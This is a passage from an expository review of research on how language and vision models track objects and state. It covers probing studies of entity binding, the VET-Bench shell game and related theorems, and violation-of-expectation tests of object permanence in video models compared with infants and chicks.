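The missing record also calls for caution because the researchers ran these probes on texts without instructions or worked examples, where both models often failed the task. CodeLlama never gave more than 29% fully correct answers for any number of operations on the queried box, even with empty boxes left out. Llama-3.1-70B gave between 26% and 56%. With two worked examples in the prompt, Llama got 91% right after one operation and 57% after seven, but the researchers did not repeat the probing under those conditions. A model might keep a better record when it does the task well, or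 keep one in a form that such simple probes cannot read.

### The remove tag

When a text puts a new object into a box, CodeLlama uses a lookback, much as it does for the opening description. Removing an object is different because the model must avoid naming an object that an earlier sentence put in the box.

To find out how the model does this, Tang and colleagues trained probes on the activations at individual words. For the sentence "Remove the jar from Box 2", a probe had to classify the jar's relation to Box 2 as absent, present or removed. It could do this from the activations at "jar" and even more accurately from those at "2". The researchers then erased this information from one word at a time. Erasing it at "jar" made CodeLlama list the jar as if nobody had removed it, while erasing it at "2" had no effect.

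The model therefore relies on what the researchers call a *remove tag*, attached to the word "jar". The tag makes the model less likely to name a jar, whichever box the question concerns. The information at "2" would have been more useful because it specifies which box the jar has left, but the model does not use it here.

This works in the original task because no two objects have the same name. If there is only one jar, then no box contains a jar once it has been removed from its box. The model can treat "jar" as a proper name, as one of Santore and Shapiro's participants did with "robot".

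Tang and colleagues realised that the tag should fail when two objects share a name. Suppose Box 0 contains a pill, Box 3 contains a jar and another pill, and somebody removes the pill from Box 0. Box 3 still contains a jar and a pill, but a tag on the word "pill" should suppress both pills, leaving only the jar in the answer. CodeLlama-13B dropped the second pill in 56% of cases, and Llama-3.1-70B in 27%.

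They also predicted failures in two other situations and tested each with 300 texts. The repair columns show how often the missing object returned to a wrong answer when they erased the tag in the single layer where erasing it worked best.

| What happens | What the model should still list | CodeLlama-13B: object dropped | CodeLlama-13B: repaired | Llama-3.1-70B: object dropped | Llama-3.1-70B: repaired |
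|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody removes a pill from Box 0 while another pill is in Box 3 | The pill in Box 3 | 56% | 73% | 27% | 74% |
| The text says to remove the hat from Box 0, but the only hat is in Box 3 | The hat in Box 3 | 84% | 66% | 49% | 59% |
| Somebody removes the peach from Box 1 and then puts it in Box 0 | The peach in Box 0 | 62% | 24% | 1% | 50% |

The pills example provides the clearest evidence. In the hat example, a sensible reader might assume that the writer confused the boxes and meant Box 3. In the peach example, a model has to recognise that the second operation overrides the first, and erasing a tag cannot supply the order of the operations. Llama's 50% repair rate on this example means little because it comes from only a handful of failures.

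The repair rates matter because a model might leave out the second pill for a reason other than the tag. CodeLlama often lists only some of a box's contents even when nobody has removed anything. Erasing the tag restored the pill in 73% of the 56%, or about 41% of all texts, and in about 20% of all texts for Llama. In those cases, the tag most likely caused the omission.

These results also show that the models have more than labels. Llama kept the second pill 73% of the time, so it must usually have distinguished the two pills by something other than the word "pill". In most of the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models tested, removing an object from the queried box lowered it further in the model's ranking of possible answers than removing it from another box did. Information about the box therefore has some effect, but in the models that fail it is too weak to override the tag. The effect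 does not come only from training on code, because Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B also showed it.

### Swapping contents without rewriting them

A model can also update a binding based on the boxes instead of the objects' names. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, a June 2026 study, used texts in which Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. Somebody swaps the contents of R and S, and the model must then say what is in R. If the model kept a running record, it would bind R to the sock and S to the rabbit straight after the swap.

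The study found that the models instead leave the original bindings in place and redirect the lookup. If R, S and T have the binding IDs 1, 2 and 3, the swap works like a rule for reading them:

$$\rho(1) = 2, \qquad \rho(2) = 1, \qquad \rho(3) = 3.$$

For a question about R, the ID starts at 1, the rule changes it to 2, and the model retrieves the sock, which had ID 2 in the opening description.

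Two experiments support this account. In the first, the researchers copied activations between texts at the end of the swap sentence and at the point where the answer begins. If the model rewrites its record, the new record should already be present at the end of the swap sentence. Copying activations there had only a limited effect, on the box that the swap question concerned, while copying them where the answer begins had a much stronger effect for all three boxes.

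In the second experiment, the researchers changed where one group of attention heads in Gemma-2 9B attended, without changing the objects in the text. They copied the heads' attention pattern from a text in which the answer was at a different place in the list. The model's score for "rabbit", the object at that place in the original text, rose by 6.79. As a control, they copied the pattern from a text that had different objects but required the same lookup. The score for that text's answer rose by only 0.26. The heads therefore control which binding the model looks up, not which object that binding contains.

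A small part of the model was enough for most of this behaviour. With 38 of its 672 attention heads active and the rest held at their average outputs, Gemma-2 9B answered 89% of the questions correctly, compared with 100% for the whole model and 34% for random sets of heads. The researchers found similar circuits in Gemma-3 12B, Llama-3.2 3B and Llama-3.1 8B, although the models differed in how their heads matched the IDs.

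The rebinding circuit is consistent with Tang and colleagues' conclusion that models gather facts when asked, but it is less crude than the remove tag. Because it redirects the lookup from one box to another, it should in principle work even if two boxes contain objects with the same name. The study did not test this. Every object in its texts had a different name, and only one swap affected the answer.

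### Networks that do compute the whole arrangement

Transformers can learn to represent the complete, current arrangement of objects if their training requires it. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained small GPT-2 and Pythia models on sequences of rearrangements of three or five objects. The models had to give the new order of all the objects after every rearrangement. Probes could recover the whole order from activations in the later layers. Tang and colleagues looked for this kind of information in CodeLlama and did not find it.

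Even these networks did not update the order one step at a time. Some of them combined neighbouring rearrangements into larger ones, much as one can add four numbers by first adding two pairs. If $a_t$ is the rearrangement at step $t$, the activation at that step after layer $\ell$ represents approximately

$$h_{t,\ell} = a_{t-2^\ell+1} \cdots a_{t-1}\, a_t,$$

the combined effect of the last $2^\ell$ rearrangements. One layer covers two steps, two layers cover four, and seven layers cover 128, which is more than the 100 steps in the training sequences.

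Other networks first computed whether the rearrangements so far amounted to an odd or even number of swaps between two objects, which rules out half the possible orders. These networks then worked out the exact order by combining rearrangements. They were generally less accurate on longer sequences than the first group. In both groups, accuracy was perfect up to a length close to that of the training sequences and then fell steeply.

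Tang and colleagues suggest that language models behave differently because texts about boxes name the objects in every operation. A model can collect the sentences that mention a box or an object without working out the full arrangement. The training also differs, because having to report the order after every step constantly encourages a network to compute it, while a story seldom requires a list of where everything is. Li, Guo and Andreas do not settle whether language models use the same mechanisms for situations described in ordinary language.

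### Old facts and written reasoning

If models gather facts when asked, they can choose an outdated fact over the current one. *When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with texts that repeatedly assign new values to the same variable. In one set of experiments, Qwen2.5-7B gave 333 wrong answers, and 331 of them were old values of the variable in the question, so the model had hardly ever confused one variable with another.

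In separate tests with conversations about changing preferences, the current value was still available in Qwen's activations when the model answered with an old one. A probe on those activations gave the current value an average probability of 84.8%. The model also attended relatively more to old values on these mistakes than when it answered correctly. One would expect this kind of error from a system that keeps old and new facts side by side and chooses between them at the end.

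Newer models that write out their reasoning before answering handle simple replacements well. When a text contained 256 old values before the current one, GPT-4o gave an old value in 32 of 36 cases, even when it could write a sentence of reasoning first. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which reasoned at greater length, were right every time.

Chains of dependent changes are much harder. Guo and colleagues wrote logs of a warehouse or a software build, with 16 slots that each hold one item. Each of 2,048 operations cycles the contents of two, three or four slots, but some operations are cancelled or happen only in a test environment and must be ignored. The task is to identify which item is in one slot at the end.

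| Model | Correct from the full log | Correct when given the final contents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18 of 40 | 40 of 40 |

In nine of Opus's failures, the answer reached the 128,000-token limit before it was finished. The models could not run code, which would have made the task easy. Their developers have since released newer models.

In all 31 written answers that Opus finished, it started from the slot in the question and traced the item backwards through the log. This is a written form of gathering when asked. In six of the nine unfinished answers, Opus instead began a running record, simulating all 16 slots from the start of the log. Claude Sonnet 5 also tried this in a pilot with four logs and ran out of space every time. Keeping a complete record in writing is possible, but it takes far more work than tracing a single item.

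A single mistake can ruin a long trace. In one of Opus's wrong answers, the trace was correct for the 210 most recent moves, back to operation 514, where Opus chose the wrong slot from a cycle. At that rate, a trace through the whole log would involve about 280 moves, and a model that got each move right 99.7% of the time would complete it without a mistake only 43% of the time. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) found a similar problem in a sample of 2,847 failed reasoning traces from 12 models. The most common failure, at 35%, was putting one element in the wrong position and carrying the error forward.

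The correct answers on these logs are therefore fairly strong evidence that the models can track individuals, while the low scores are weak evidence that they cannot. The operations in the box task mention objects by name, so a model can search for the word "pill", but the operations in the logs mention only slots. To identify the item that ends up in a slot, Opus had to trace it back through the log from slot to slot, and it found the item's name only at the beginning. This procedure would work even if all 16 items looked exactly alike.

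## Testing whether a model can follow identical objects

In the warehouse logs, Claude Opus 4.8 could trace an item without information about its appearance, because the text stated which slots exchanged contents. In a video, a model has to detect the exchanges from the images. The simplest test of this is the shell game, in which somebody hides a ball under one of three identical cups, slides the cups around and asks where the ball is. Because the cups look alike, the cup that covered the ball can be identified at the end only by its continuous path. Pylyshyn and Storm tested people in the same way with identical crosses.

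The video also has to show the paths in enough detail to match each object from one frame to the next. Suppose that no object moves further than $d$ between consecutive frames, and that any two objects are always more than $2d$ apart. Each object then has exactly one possible match in the next frame, because two candidates within $d$ of it would be within $2d$ of each other. Liu and Lee (2026) use this condition in *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* to make sure their test has a right answer. If two identical cups could have swapped places between frames, the only justified answer would be "unknown".

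### A shuffle worked by hand

Positions 1, 2 and 3 are the left, middle and right, and (1 2) means swapping whichever cups are at positions 1 and 2. The cups have no marks, so the letters A, B and C in the table are only for the reader. The ball starts under cup A.

| Swap | Cups from left to right | Position of the ball |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A B C | 1 |
| (1 2) | B A C | 2 |
| (2 3) | B C A | 3 |
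| (1 3) | A C B | 1 |
| (1 2) | C A B | 2 |
| (2 3) | C B A | 3 |

Each swap is a *permutation*, a rearrangement of a fixed set of things, and carrying out several in a row gives another permutation. With the first swap written on the right, the whole shuffle is

$$\pi = (2\,3)(1\,2)(1\,3)(2\,3)(1\,2) = (1\,3).$$

The five swaps have the same overall effect as exchanging the left and right cups once, so the ball ends up on the right.

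The order of the swaps matters. The first two take the ball from left to right, but in the opposite order they would leave it in the middle. Missing a single swap can also lead to the wrong answer. For example, a viewer who overlooked the third swap would choose the middle cup.

### VET-Bench and the clues in an older test

In March 2026, Liu and Lee released VET-Bench, short for Visual Entity Tracking Benchmark. It has 50 computer-generated videos of the cup game and 50 of a card game in which the viewer must follow the Queen of Hearts after it turns face down. Each video lasts about 12 seconds and has three objects and five swaps. Every swap takes two seconds, so even a model that samples one frame per second captures part of each swap. A viewer can't tell from any single frame which two objects are trading places.

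Every existing model that Liu and Lee tested scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. With 50 videos per game, a guesser would usually score between 20% and 46%, so the small differences between models mean little. Most models were almost perfect when the cups did not move, because the opening frames gave the answer. A single swap caused a large drop in accuracy. Even with only two cups, where the answer depends only on whether the number of swaps is odd or even, the models did no better than chance.

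Some models answered without any reasoning. Others described the shuffle vaguely and concluded that the cups had returned to their original positions, so the ball must be where it started. The arrangement looked the same because there were cups in the same three places, but the models wrongly took this to mean that each cup was back where it began. Gemini-3-Pro and Gemini-3-Flash reasoned more carefully. They listed the swaps and correctly updated the ball's position after each one, but they often listed the wrong swaps, and sometimes invented swaps when nothing moved.

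These errors suggest that the models had more trouble seeing the swaps than tracking their consequences. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Visual State Tracking in Multimodal Video Understanding*, tested this directly on a few simple tasks, such as following a rolling die. Models that failed with the video solved the same tasks almost perfectly when given a written description of each event. Most of the benchmark's videos were too complicated to transcribe this way.

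Models had looked much better on an older benchmark, the Perception Test, which contains real recordings of cup games. Gemini-3-Pro scored 80% on them, but Liu and Lee found that many of the 189 clips could be answered without following the cups. Some had distinctive or transparent cups, and a few continued until somebody lifted the cups. On the 107 clips without such clues, Gemini-3-Pro scored 36%. On the 65 of those with three cups and at least one swap, it scored 31%. Most of its original success therefore came from recognising a cup by its appearance or from clips in which there was nothing to follow.

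### A theorem about five or more objects

Liu and Lee also asked whether transformers can do this kind of tracking at all. They proved that, for any fixed number of identical objects that is five or more, deciding whether every object has ended up where it started is *NC¹-complete*.

NC¹ and TC⁰ are classes of problems, defined by how many steps a circuit has to perform in sequence when it can do many others in parallel. That number stays fixed for a problem in TC⁰ however long the input is, but may grow with the logarithm of the input's length for a problem in NC¹, so doubling the input adds only a constant number of steps. A problem is NC¹-complete if it belongs to NC¹ and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

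Liu and Lee show that the tracking problem is in NC¹ by matching each object with its only possible successor in the next frame, which gives one small permutation per pair of frames. A circuit can combine neighbouring permutations, then combine the results, and so on, much like some of the networks that Li, Guo and Andreas trained. Liu and Lee then show that the problem is as hard as any in NC¹ by converting a known NC¹-complete problem into it. That problem is to work out whether a list of swaps among five things leaves everything in place. They turn any such list into a video in which one object passes above the other for each swap, so anything that could answer the question about the video could also solve the original problem.

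Earlier work had shown that a transformer, which has a fixed number of layers, can solve only problems in TC⁰ if it answers without writing out intermediate steps. If TC⁰ is strictly smaller than NC¹, as complexity theorists generally conjecture, no such transformer can track five identical objects through videos of every length. Liu and Lee print the condition as TC⁰ ⊆ NC¹, which must be a misprint for TC⁰ ⊊ NC¹. The printed version allows the two classes to be equal, and the conclusion would not follow if they were.

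Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) note in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* that recurrent networks, which update an internal state at every step of the input, can follow such permutations. A transformer can also get around the limit by writing down intermediate results, since each word it writes becomes input for further computation.

The theorem does not explain why models failed on VET-Bench. It concerns videos of any length, whereas five swaps of three cups can happen in only $3^5 = 243$ ways, few enough for a network of fixed depth to store every answer. The theorem also requires at least five objects, as Liu and Lee acknowledge. For three objects, Li, Guo and Andreas describe a method of fixed depth that works at any length. It breaks the shuffle into swaps and rotations of all three objects, then computes only whether the number of swaps is odd and the remainder when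 the number of rotations is divided by three.

Errors on short inputs must therefore have another cause. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (Lee, 2026) makes the same point with an example. Without visible reasoning, the text model Qwen3.8-27B tracked five items through two rearrangements in only 3 of 100 cases, compared with 96 when it wrote out its steps.

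Training is one possible cause. Liu and Lee trained a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, on 500 cup-game videos using only the final answers, and it still performed no better than chance after 60 passes through the data. In *Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2026) later trained Qwen3.5-4B to answer both VET-Bench games perfectly without writing any reasoning. Their training also required the model to give the ball's position after every quarter of a second of video. The two experiments used different models and amounts of data, so this extra feedback may not fully explain the difference. But the second experiment shows that a transformer can learn to answer this test directly.

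### Writing down the path

Liu and Lee's solution was to have a model write down the object's path before answering, a method they call *Spatiotemporal Grounded Chain-of-Thought*, or SGCoT. They used Molmo2, an open model already trained to follow objects in videos. When asked to track an object, Molmo2 can list the object's coordinates every half second. But when asked where the Queen of Hearts was at the end, it answered immediately and did no better than chance.

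Three minutes of training on 300 text examples taught the model to produce the coordinates first and then base its answer on them. The examples contained made-up paths and no video, and the training graded only the answer that followed each path. The model then scored 92% on the cup game and 90% on the card game. When it failed, the path it wrote usually jumped from one object to an identical one.

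The list of coordinates records one particular card's movements in a form anyone can check, and it contains no description of the card. The skill did not carry over to real recordings. *Ask About the Right Moment* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same model's accuracy was 32.7% on the 107 filtered clips from the Perception Test.

### What changed by autumn 2026

Yang and colleagues' October 2026 tests show that the March finding no longer holds for the best closed models. Their GPT-6.1 results are for the Sol version. The last column of the table covers the 107 real clips.

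| Model | VET-Bench cups | VET-Bench cards | Real cup games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 34% | 40% | 36.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 94% | 96% | 68.2% |
| GPT-6.1 | 100% | 100% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B (open) | 32% | 38% | 35.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B (open) | 36% | 28% | 36.4% |

Open models from eight families scored between 22% and 40% on VET-Bench. They included Qwen3.5-397B, so size alone did not solve the problem.

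The benchmark videos were public before OpenAI trained GPT-6.1, so the model might have memorised the answers. To check, Yang and colleagues generated 56 new card videos, and GPT-6.1 answered all of them correctly. They also mirrored the real clips, swapping left and right. On the 103 clips that still had a correct option after mirroring, the model scored 91.3%, compared with 92.2% on the originals. Mirroring changed the correct answer for 56 clips, and GPT-6.1 kept its old answer for only four of them. Memorisation therefore explains little, if any, of its success.

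Reasoning before answering seems to be important for some of these models. When Ye and colleagues tested GPT-6 Sol, an earlier model, it scored 30% on the cups and 26% on the cards without reasoning, and 84% and 92% with it.

### Leaving identity to a separate tracker

Yang and colleagues also found a way to make weaker models succeed without further training. Their method, *Track, Then Bind*, relies on SAM 2.1, a specialised tracking system that can follow a cup but has no idea which cup a question is about. A vision-language model has the opposite strengths. The method combines them as follows:

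1. The vision-language model reads the question, lists the objects to follow and draws boxes around them.
2. The tracker follows each cup through the video and gives it a number.
3. The program looks for the moment when the target can be identified, such as just before the ball disappears or while the queen is face up.
4. The vision-language model sees the numbered cups around that moment and says which one the ball went under. If the program could not find the moment, the model sees the whole video but gets the same question.
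5. The program looks up where that number ended up and states it in words. The vision-language model answers from this text, without seeing the video again.

The model normally has to identify the target only once, when the evidence is visible, and the tracker follows it from there, though the model still has other tasks along the way. With the tracker, Qwen3-VL-8B improved from 28% to 100% on both VET-Bench games and from 33.6% to 51.4% on the real clips.

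Variations on the cup game show that Qwen3-VL-8B did little of the tracking itself. When Yang and colleagues kept the numbered tracks but asked where the ball was at the end, instead of right after somebody hid it, accuracy fell to 28%. When they gave the model the correct tracking facts together with the shuffled video, it scored 38%, because it often answered from its own misreading of the video even though those facts contained the answer.

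The tracker needed 30 frames per second on the card videos that Yang and colleagues used to develop the method. At 10 frames per second, the system answered only 21 of 56 correctly, because the tracker confused identical cards that crossed quickly. Liu and Lee's distance condition is meant to prevent this confusion.

The method lowered GPT-6.1's accuracy on the real clips from 92.5% to 71.0%. Of the 31 errors, 26 came from choosing the wrong track or from faulty tracking. The tracker has difficulty with small hidden objects and can lose a cup when the player's hands cross. GPT-6.1 can follow the cups more reliably than the tracker can, so it is less accurate when it relies on the tracker.

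### Lower scores on everyday videos

A model that succeeds at the shell game may still track objects poorly in other settings. *TOC-Bench* (Chen, Meng et al., 2026) contains 2,323 questions about objects in 1,951 real videos. They cover, for example, how often an object disappeared, whether it left the picture or something covered it, and which of two events came first. The researchers removed questions that a model could answer from the text alone, from a single frame or from frames in the wrong order.

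People answered 89.3% of the questions correctly, and the best model tested, GPT-5.5, answered 47.1%. It was especially poor at counting events (18.3%) and putting them in order (24.8%). Yang and colleagues found that GPT-6.1 reached 52.5% on a subset of 1,845 questions.

These scores don't contradict the shell-game results, because hardly any of the questions require telling identical objects apart. In one category, the model must say whether a returning object is the same one as before, but Yang and colleagues' subset has only 16 of these questions. In Chen and colleagues' tests, small models scored anywhere from 0% to 100% on that category, which makes it a poor measure of tracking.

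Most models also received only 32 frames from videos that lasted 29 seconds on average, so a brief disappearance could fall between two frames. Yang and colleagues used their tracker to write a timeline of when each object was visible. Adding this timeline to the question raised GPT-6.1's score to 57.7% and Qwen3-VL-8B's from 25.1% to 43.0%.

Missing frames are probably not the main problem, however. Yu and colleagues slowed down some of their simulated videos so that each event covered more frames, but models improved only slightly. On their full benchmark, which also includes tasks such as counting turned pages, people scored 90.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 44%.

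Counting events and following an individual object also seem to be separate skills. *Temporal Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a training method that made a model better at questions about running totals but only raised its VET-Bench score from 31% to 33%.

### What a high score leaves open

GPT-6.1's results rule out the simplest alternative to tracking, which is that it only labels the cups. A system with only labels would have to guess, so GPT-6.1 must use the cups' motion to work out which is which, but its score does not show how. Ye and colleagues compared several systems on the short cup game and then on longer videos with 16 swaps, and some that scored the same on the short game work in completely different ways.

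| System | 5 swaps | 16 swaps | How it keeps track of the ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, trained on the game | 100% | 37% | In its activations, in higher layers after each swap |
| RecurrentVLM | 100% | 91% | In its activations, in the same layers throughout |
| Track, Then Bind | 100% | 83% | In a separate tracker |
| Molmo2 with SGCoT | 92% | 70% | In written coordinates |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 96% | 34% | Unknown, probably in written reasoning |
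| GPT-6 Sol, with reasoning | 84% | 78% | Unknown, probably in written reasoning |

The first two systems show why it helps to look inside a model. Ye and colleagues used games in which a single image shows each swap, and trained probes to read the ball's position from each layer after every swap. In the trained Qwen3.5-4B, the position first became readable about one attention layer higher for every two swaps. The model has eight attention layers, and after about ten swaps the probes could no longer find the ball. The researchers hypothesize that the model combines each new swap with the previous result one layer further up, until it runs out of layers.

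In RecurrentVLM, their modified version of the same model, a layer computes the keys and values for past frames from its own output, rather than from its input as in an ordinary transformer. The result of one swap is therefore available to the same layer at the next swap. Probes could read the ball's position after the fourth attention layer throughout games of 100 swaps, with an average accuracy of about 95%. Researchers did not find this kind of running record in language models given text about boxes. RecurrentVLM's success on long games suggests that it also uses the record.

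The drop in Claude Opus 5.5's score is harder to interpret. If it had the same small chance of going wrong at every swap, its 96% after five swaps would imply about

$$0.96^{16/5} \approx 88\%$$

after 16, far more than the 34% that Ye and colleagues measured. Something must get worse as the video gets longer, but the score doesn't reveal whether the model stops seeing the swaps correctly or loses its place in its own notes. Long chains of swaps are not the obstacle for every model. On text documents about five people who exchange rooms 1,000 times, Lee found that GPT-6.1 Sol answered all five test cases correctly. It used more reasoning for longer documents, as one would expect if it worked through the swaps in writing.

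GPT-6.1 may do something similar with videos. On the real cup games, it used an average of 125 reasoning tokens, compared with 2,740 for GPT-5.5. 125 tokens are enough to note a handful of swaps and the ball's position after each. Yang and colleagues did not test GPT-6.1 with reasoning switched off, so it is unclear whether it needs such notes.

Such notes would be a weaker kind of tracking than an object file provides. "The left and middle cups swapped" is a label for a type of event. A model could learn to recognise the three possible swaps by how they look and update a note of the ball's position ("left", "middle" or "right"). The note would always be correct, but the model might not represent any cup as an individual for longer than the two seconds a swap takes.

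A better test would use movements that do not divide into swaps, like the wandering of Pylyshyn and Storm's crosses. A model that depends on recognising swaps would have no swaps to record in such a video, while one that follows the objects should still be able to pick out the targets at the end. Experimenters could also have two cups move towards each other and then turn back. If a model reports a swap, it has recognised a familiar kind of movement without following the cups.

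## Testing what a video model keeps of a hidden object

In a shell game, the ball is hidden until the end, but the cups stay in view. A model can find the ball by following the cups, so a correct answer does not show how it represents the ball while it is hidden. A test of object permanence has to examine what a system predicts about the hidden object. Psychologists faced this problem with babies too young to answer questions, and much of the research on video models uses their solution.

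### A screen that swings through a box

The psychologist Jean Piaget concluded that infants lack object permanence until about nine months, because younger babies do not lift a cloth to get a toy underneath. But a baby could represent the toy and still be unable to combine lifting the cloth with reaching for the toy. *Object permanence in five-month-old infants* (Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman, 1985) therefore used a *violation-of-expectation* test, which requires no reaching. Experimenters show a possible and an impossible event and measure which one infants look at for longer.

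Twenty-one infants watched a screen swing back and forth through a half-circle, like a drawbridge, until they lost interest. The experimenters then placed a box behind it. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box and stopped at 120 degrees, when it reached the box. In the impossible event, it swung through the full 180 degrees, as if the box were not there. The infants had already lost interest in the full swing, so a baby who no longer represented the box should have looked longer at the new, shorter one. Instead, they looked longer at the impossible event. In a control experiment, the box stood to one side of the screen's path, and 22 other infants showed no overall preference.

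An infant who expects the screen to stop must represent something solid behind it, but not necessarily that particular box. The experiment also cannot show whether infants learn object permanence, because five-month-olds have already seen many things disappear and come back.

Some psychologists doubt that looking time measures expectations at all. Dunn and Bremner (2016), in *Investigating looking and social looking measures as an index of infant violation of expectation*, found that six-month-olds looked longer when an object had secretly changed into another, but also when they saw a new object. How often they looked at other people did differ between the two cases. A later study, *Pupillometric VoE paradigm reveals that 18- but not 10-month-olds spontaneously represent occluded objects*, measured infants' pupils instead. The age at which object permanence appears is therefore still in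 dispute.

### Chicks raised where hidden objects jump

Experimenters can control everything a chick sees, which they cannot do with a baby. Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024), in *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, hatched chicks in darkness and raised them in chambers whose walls displayed a virtual room. Each chick imprinted on the only object in that room and tried to stay close to it.

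The first eight chicks never saw anything pass behind anything else. When the object later moved behind one of two screens, all eight spent more of the next minute near that screen. In a harder version, a screen slid over the object and carried it away, and seven of the eight chose correctly.

In the second experiment, four chicks grew up in a natural world, where an object that went behind a screen always came out from behind the same screen. Four others grew up in a world where it always came out from behind the opposite screen. The chicks saw thousands of examples. In the test, the object stayed hidden. All eight chicks went to the screen it had gone behind, including the four that had only seen it reappear at the other one.

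Chicks therefore do not need to learn permanence by watching hidden objects return, and four days of contrary evidence did not remove it. Wood and colleagues suggest that it develops before hatching, when waves of spontaneous activity cross the retina much as moving objects would. A forum post, *Woods’ new preprint on object permanence*, suggests instead that a brainstem circuit, which does not learn, directs the chick to where it last saw something important. The groups were small, and chicks raised with objects that jump about in plain view do develop impaired permanence.

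If a neural network represents hidden objects, that ability must come from its architecture, training task or data. Even a network that predicts ordinary video well may not represent them.

### Prediction error as a measure of surprise

Researchers have adapted the violation-of-expectation method for video models by replacing looking time with prediction error. Many of these tests use V-JEPA, a family of models from Meta that have an *encoder* and a *predictor*. The encoder turns a video into activation vectors, one for each token (a small square of the picture over two frames). During training, some tokens are removed from the encoder's input, and the predictor learns to predict the vectors that the encoder would have produced for them. Researchers treat a large difference between the predicted vectors and the encoder's actual vectors as surprise.

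IntPhys-2019, a standard benchmark of this kind, contains pairs of possible and impossible videos. A model gets a pair right if its prediction error is larger for the impossible video, so guessing scores 50%.

The usual score averages the error over a whole video, although the impossible event may occupy one corner for a moment. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, marked where and when each violation became visible and measured the error only there. They applied both methods to 150 pairs, using a small V-JEPA model partway through training on video from cameras worn by young children. The model got 66 pairs right by the usual score and 71 by the local one, but the two methods disagreed on 43 pairs (28.7%). In 19 of those, the usual score was right even though the impossible video did not produce a higher error where the violation appeared.

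Disagreement was much lower by the end of training, about 11%, but it can still matter in finished models. A released V-JEPA model trained on similar video scored about 80% on one type of violation by the usual method and 54% by the local one, while a larger model's score rose from about 68% by the usual method to 73% by the local one.

### Comparing a guess with two possible worlds

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, designed a more direct test in October 2026. They call it a *belief probe*, though "belief" here means only which of two scenes the model's guess resembles more. They applied it to V-JEPA 2, released in 2025, as follows:

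1. They render two versions of a scene in which a ball moves across a textured background. The versions are identical up to a certain frame. After that, the ball continues in one version and is gone in the other, so they differ only in the strip along the ball's path.
2. From that frame on, they remove the strip from the encoder's input. Everything the model can still see is the same in both versions.
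3. The predictor fills in the missing tokens. Its guess is $\hat{z}$.
4. The encoder then processes both complete versions, which gives the true vectors for the same tokens, $z_{\text{present}}$ and $z_{\text{absent}}$.
5. If the guess is closer to $z_{\text{present}}$, the scene counts as "present". The researchers repeat this for 60 scenes and for each slot of 0.27 seconds, the length of two frames.

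They also measure how far the guess leans one way or the other:

$$e = \frac{\lVert \hat{z} - z_{\text{absent}} \rVert_1 - \lVert \hat{z} - z_{\text{present}} \rVert_1}{\lVert z_{\text{present}} - z_{\text{absent}} \rVert_1}.$$

$e$ is the guess's distance from the scene without the ball minus its distance from the scene with the ball, all divided by the distance between the two scenes. The distance $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute differences between the vectors' entries. A guess identical to the scene with the ball gives $e = 1$, one identical to the scene without it gives $-1$, and one equally far from both gives 0.

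A model with no memory would fill the strip with background, which counts as "absent". The right comparison is therefore a control in which no ball ever appears, rather than 50%. The table gives the share of scenes counted as "present" for three model sizes, from smallest (ViT-L) to largest (ViT-g).

| Ball and model | Just hidden | After 0.27 s | After 0.53 s | After 1.07 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
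| Moving, ViT-L | 58% | 0% | 3% | 2% |
| Moving, ViT-H | 92% | 0% | 18% | 3% |
| Moving, ViT-g | 98% | 17% | 10% | 3% |
| Moving, control for ViT-H | 30% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Stationary, ViT-L | 95% | 25% | 23% | 12% |
| Stationary, ViT-H | 100% | 83% | 63% | 52% |
| Stationary, ViT-g | 100% | 12% | 27% | 3% |
| Stationary, control for ViT-H | 67% | 23% | 7% | 0% |

All three models lost a moving ball almost immediately. They kept a stationary ball in some scenes, but copying the last visible frame would have kept it in 97% to 98% of scenes on average. In another version, a box closed over the ball and later opened. When the box had moved while closed, ViT-H's prediction contained the ball in 5% of scenes after half a second and in none after two seconds.

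A conventional probe on the encoder's activations detected a visible ball every time. For 3.5 seconds after a ball went into a box, a probe on the closed box's own tokens could tell that it was inside with 91% to 100% accuracy, so the encoder was not the problem. When Xie and Alanwar applied the encoder's probe to the predictor's guess, it found the ball in 2% of scenes after half a second and in none later. The encoder's success is not quite memory, however, because it processes all 32 frames of a clip together, and the tokens for the closed box can draw directly on the frames in which the ball went in.

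### A weak trace, and the effect of masking

The model may still keep some information about the object when the result is "absent". For ViT-H and a moving ball, $e$ fell from +0.014 to −0.030 in the first 0.27 seconds, a small change that happened to cross zero. In the control without a ball, $e$ was −0.094. On another scale, where 0 is the scene without the ball and 1 is the scene with it, the model's guess was at 0.43 after half a second and 0.33 after almost three seconds, compared with 0.14 and 0.13 for the control.

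Such a trace could reflect uncertainty about whether the ball is there. V-JEPA 2 is trained to minimise absolute error, which favours predicting the more likely of two outcomes. If the model assigned a 40% probability to the ball being there, its prediction could fall on the "absent" side in every scene. The probe therefore measures what a system relying on the predictor's output would receive, not the probability the model assigns to the ball being there.

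The result also depends on what else the model can see. In V-JEPA's training, the hidden blocks stay hidden for the whole clip and cover about 90% of the picture, whereas the probe hides only one strip. When Xie and Alanwar imitated the training conditions, ViT-H kept the moving ball for 1.1 seconds, but the other two sizes still lost it within 0.3 seconds. One possible explanation is that when visible background surrounds the hidden area, the predictor copies from that background at the same instant and makes little use of the past. Consistent with this, making the ball visible again in the last four frames changed the guess only in the slot immediately before those frames.

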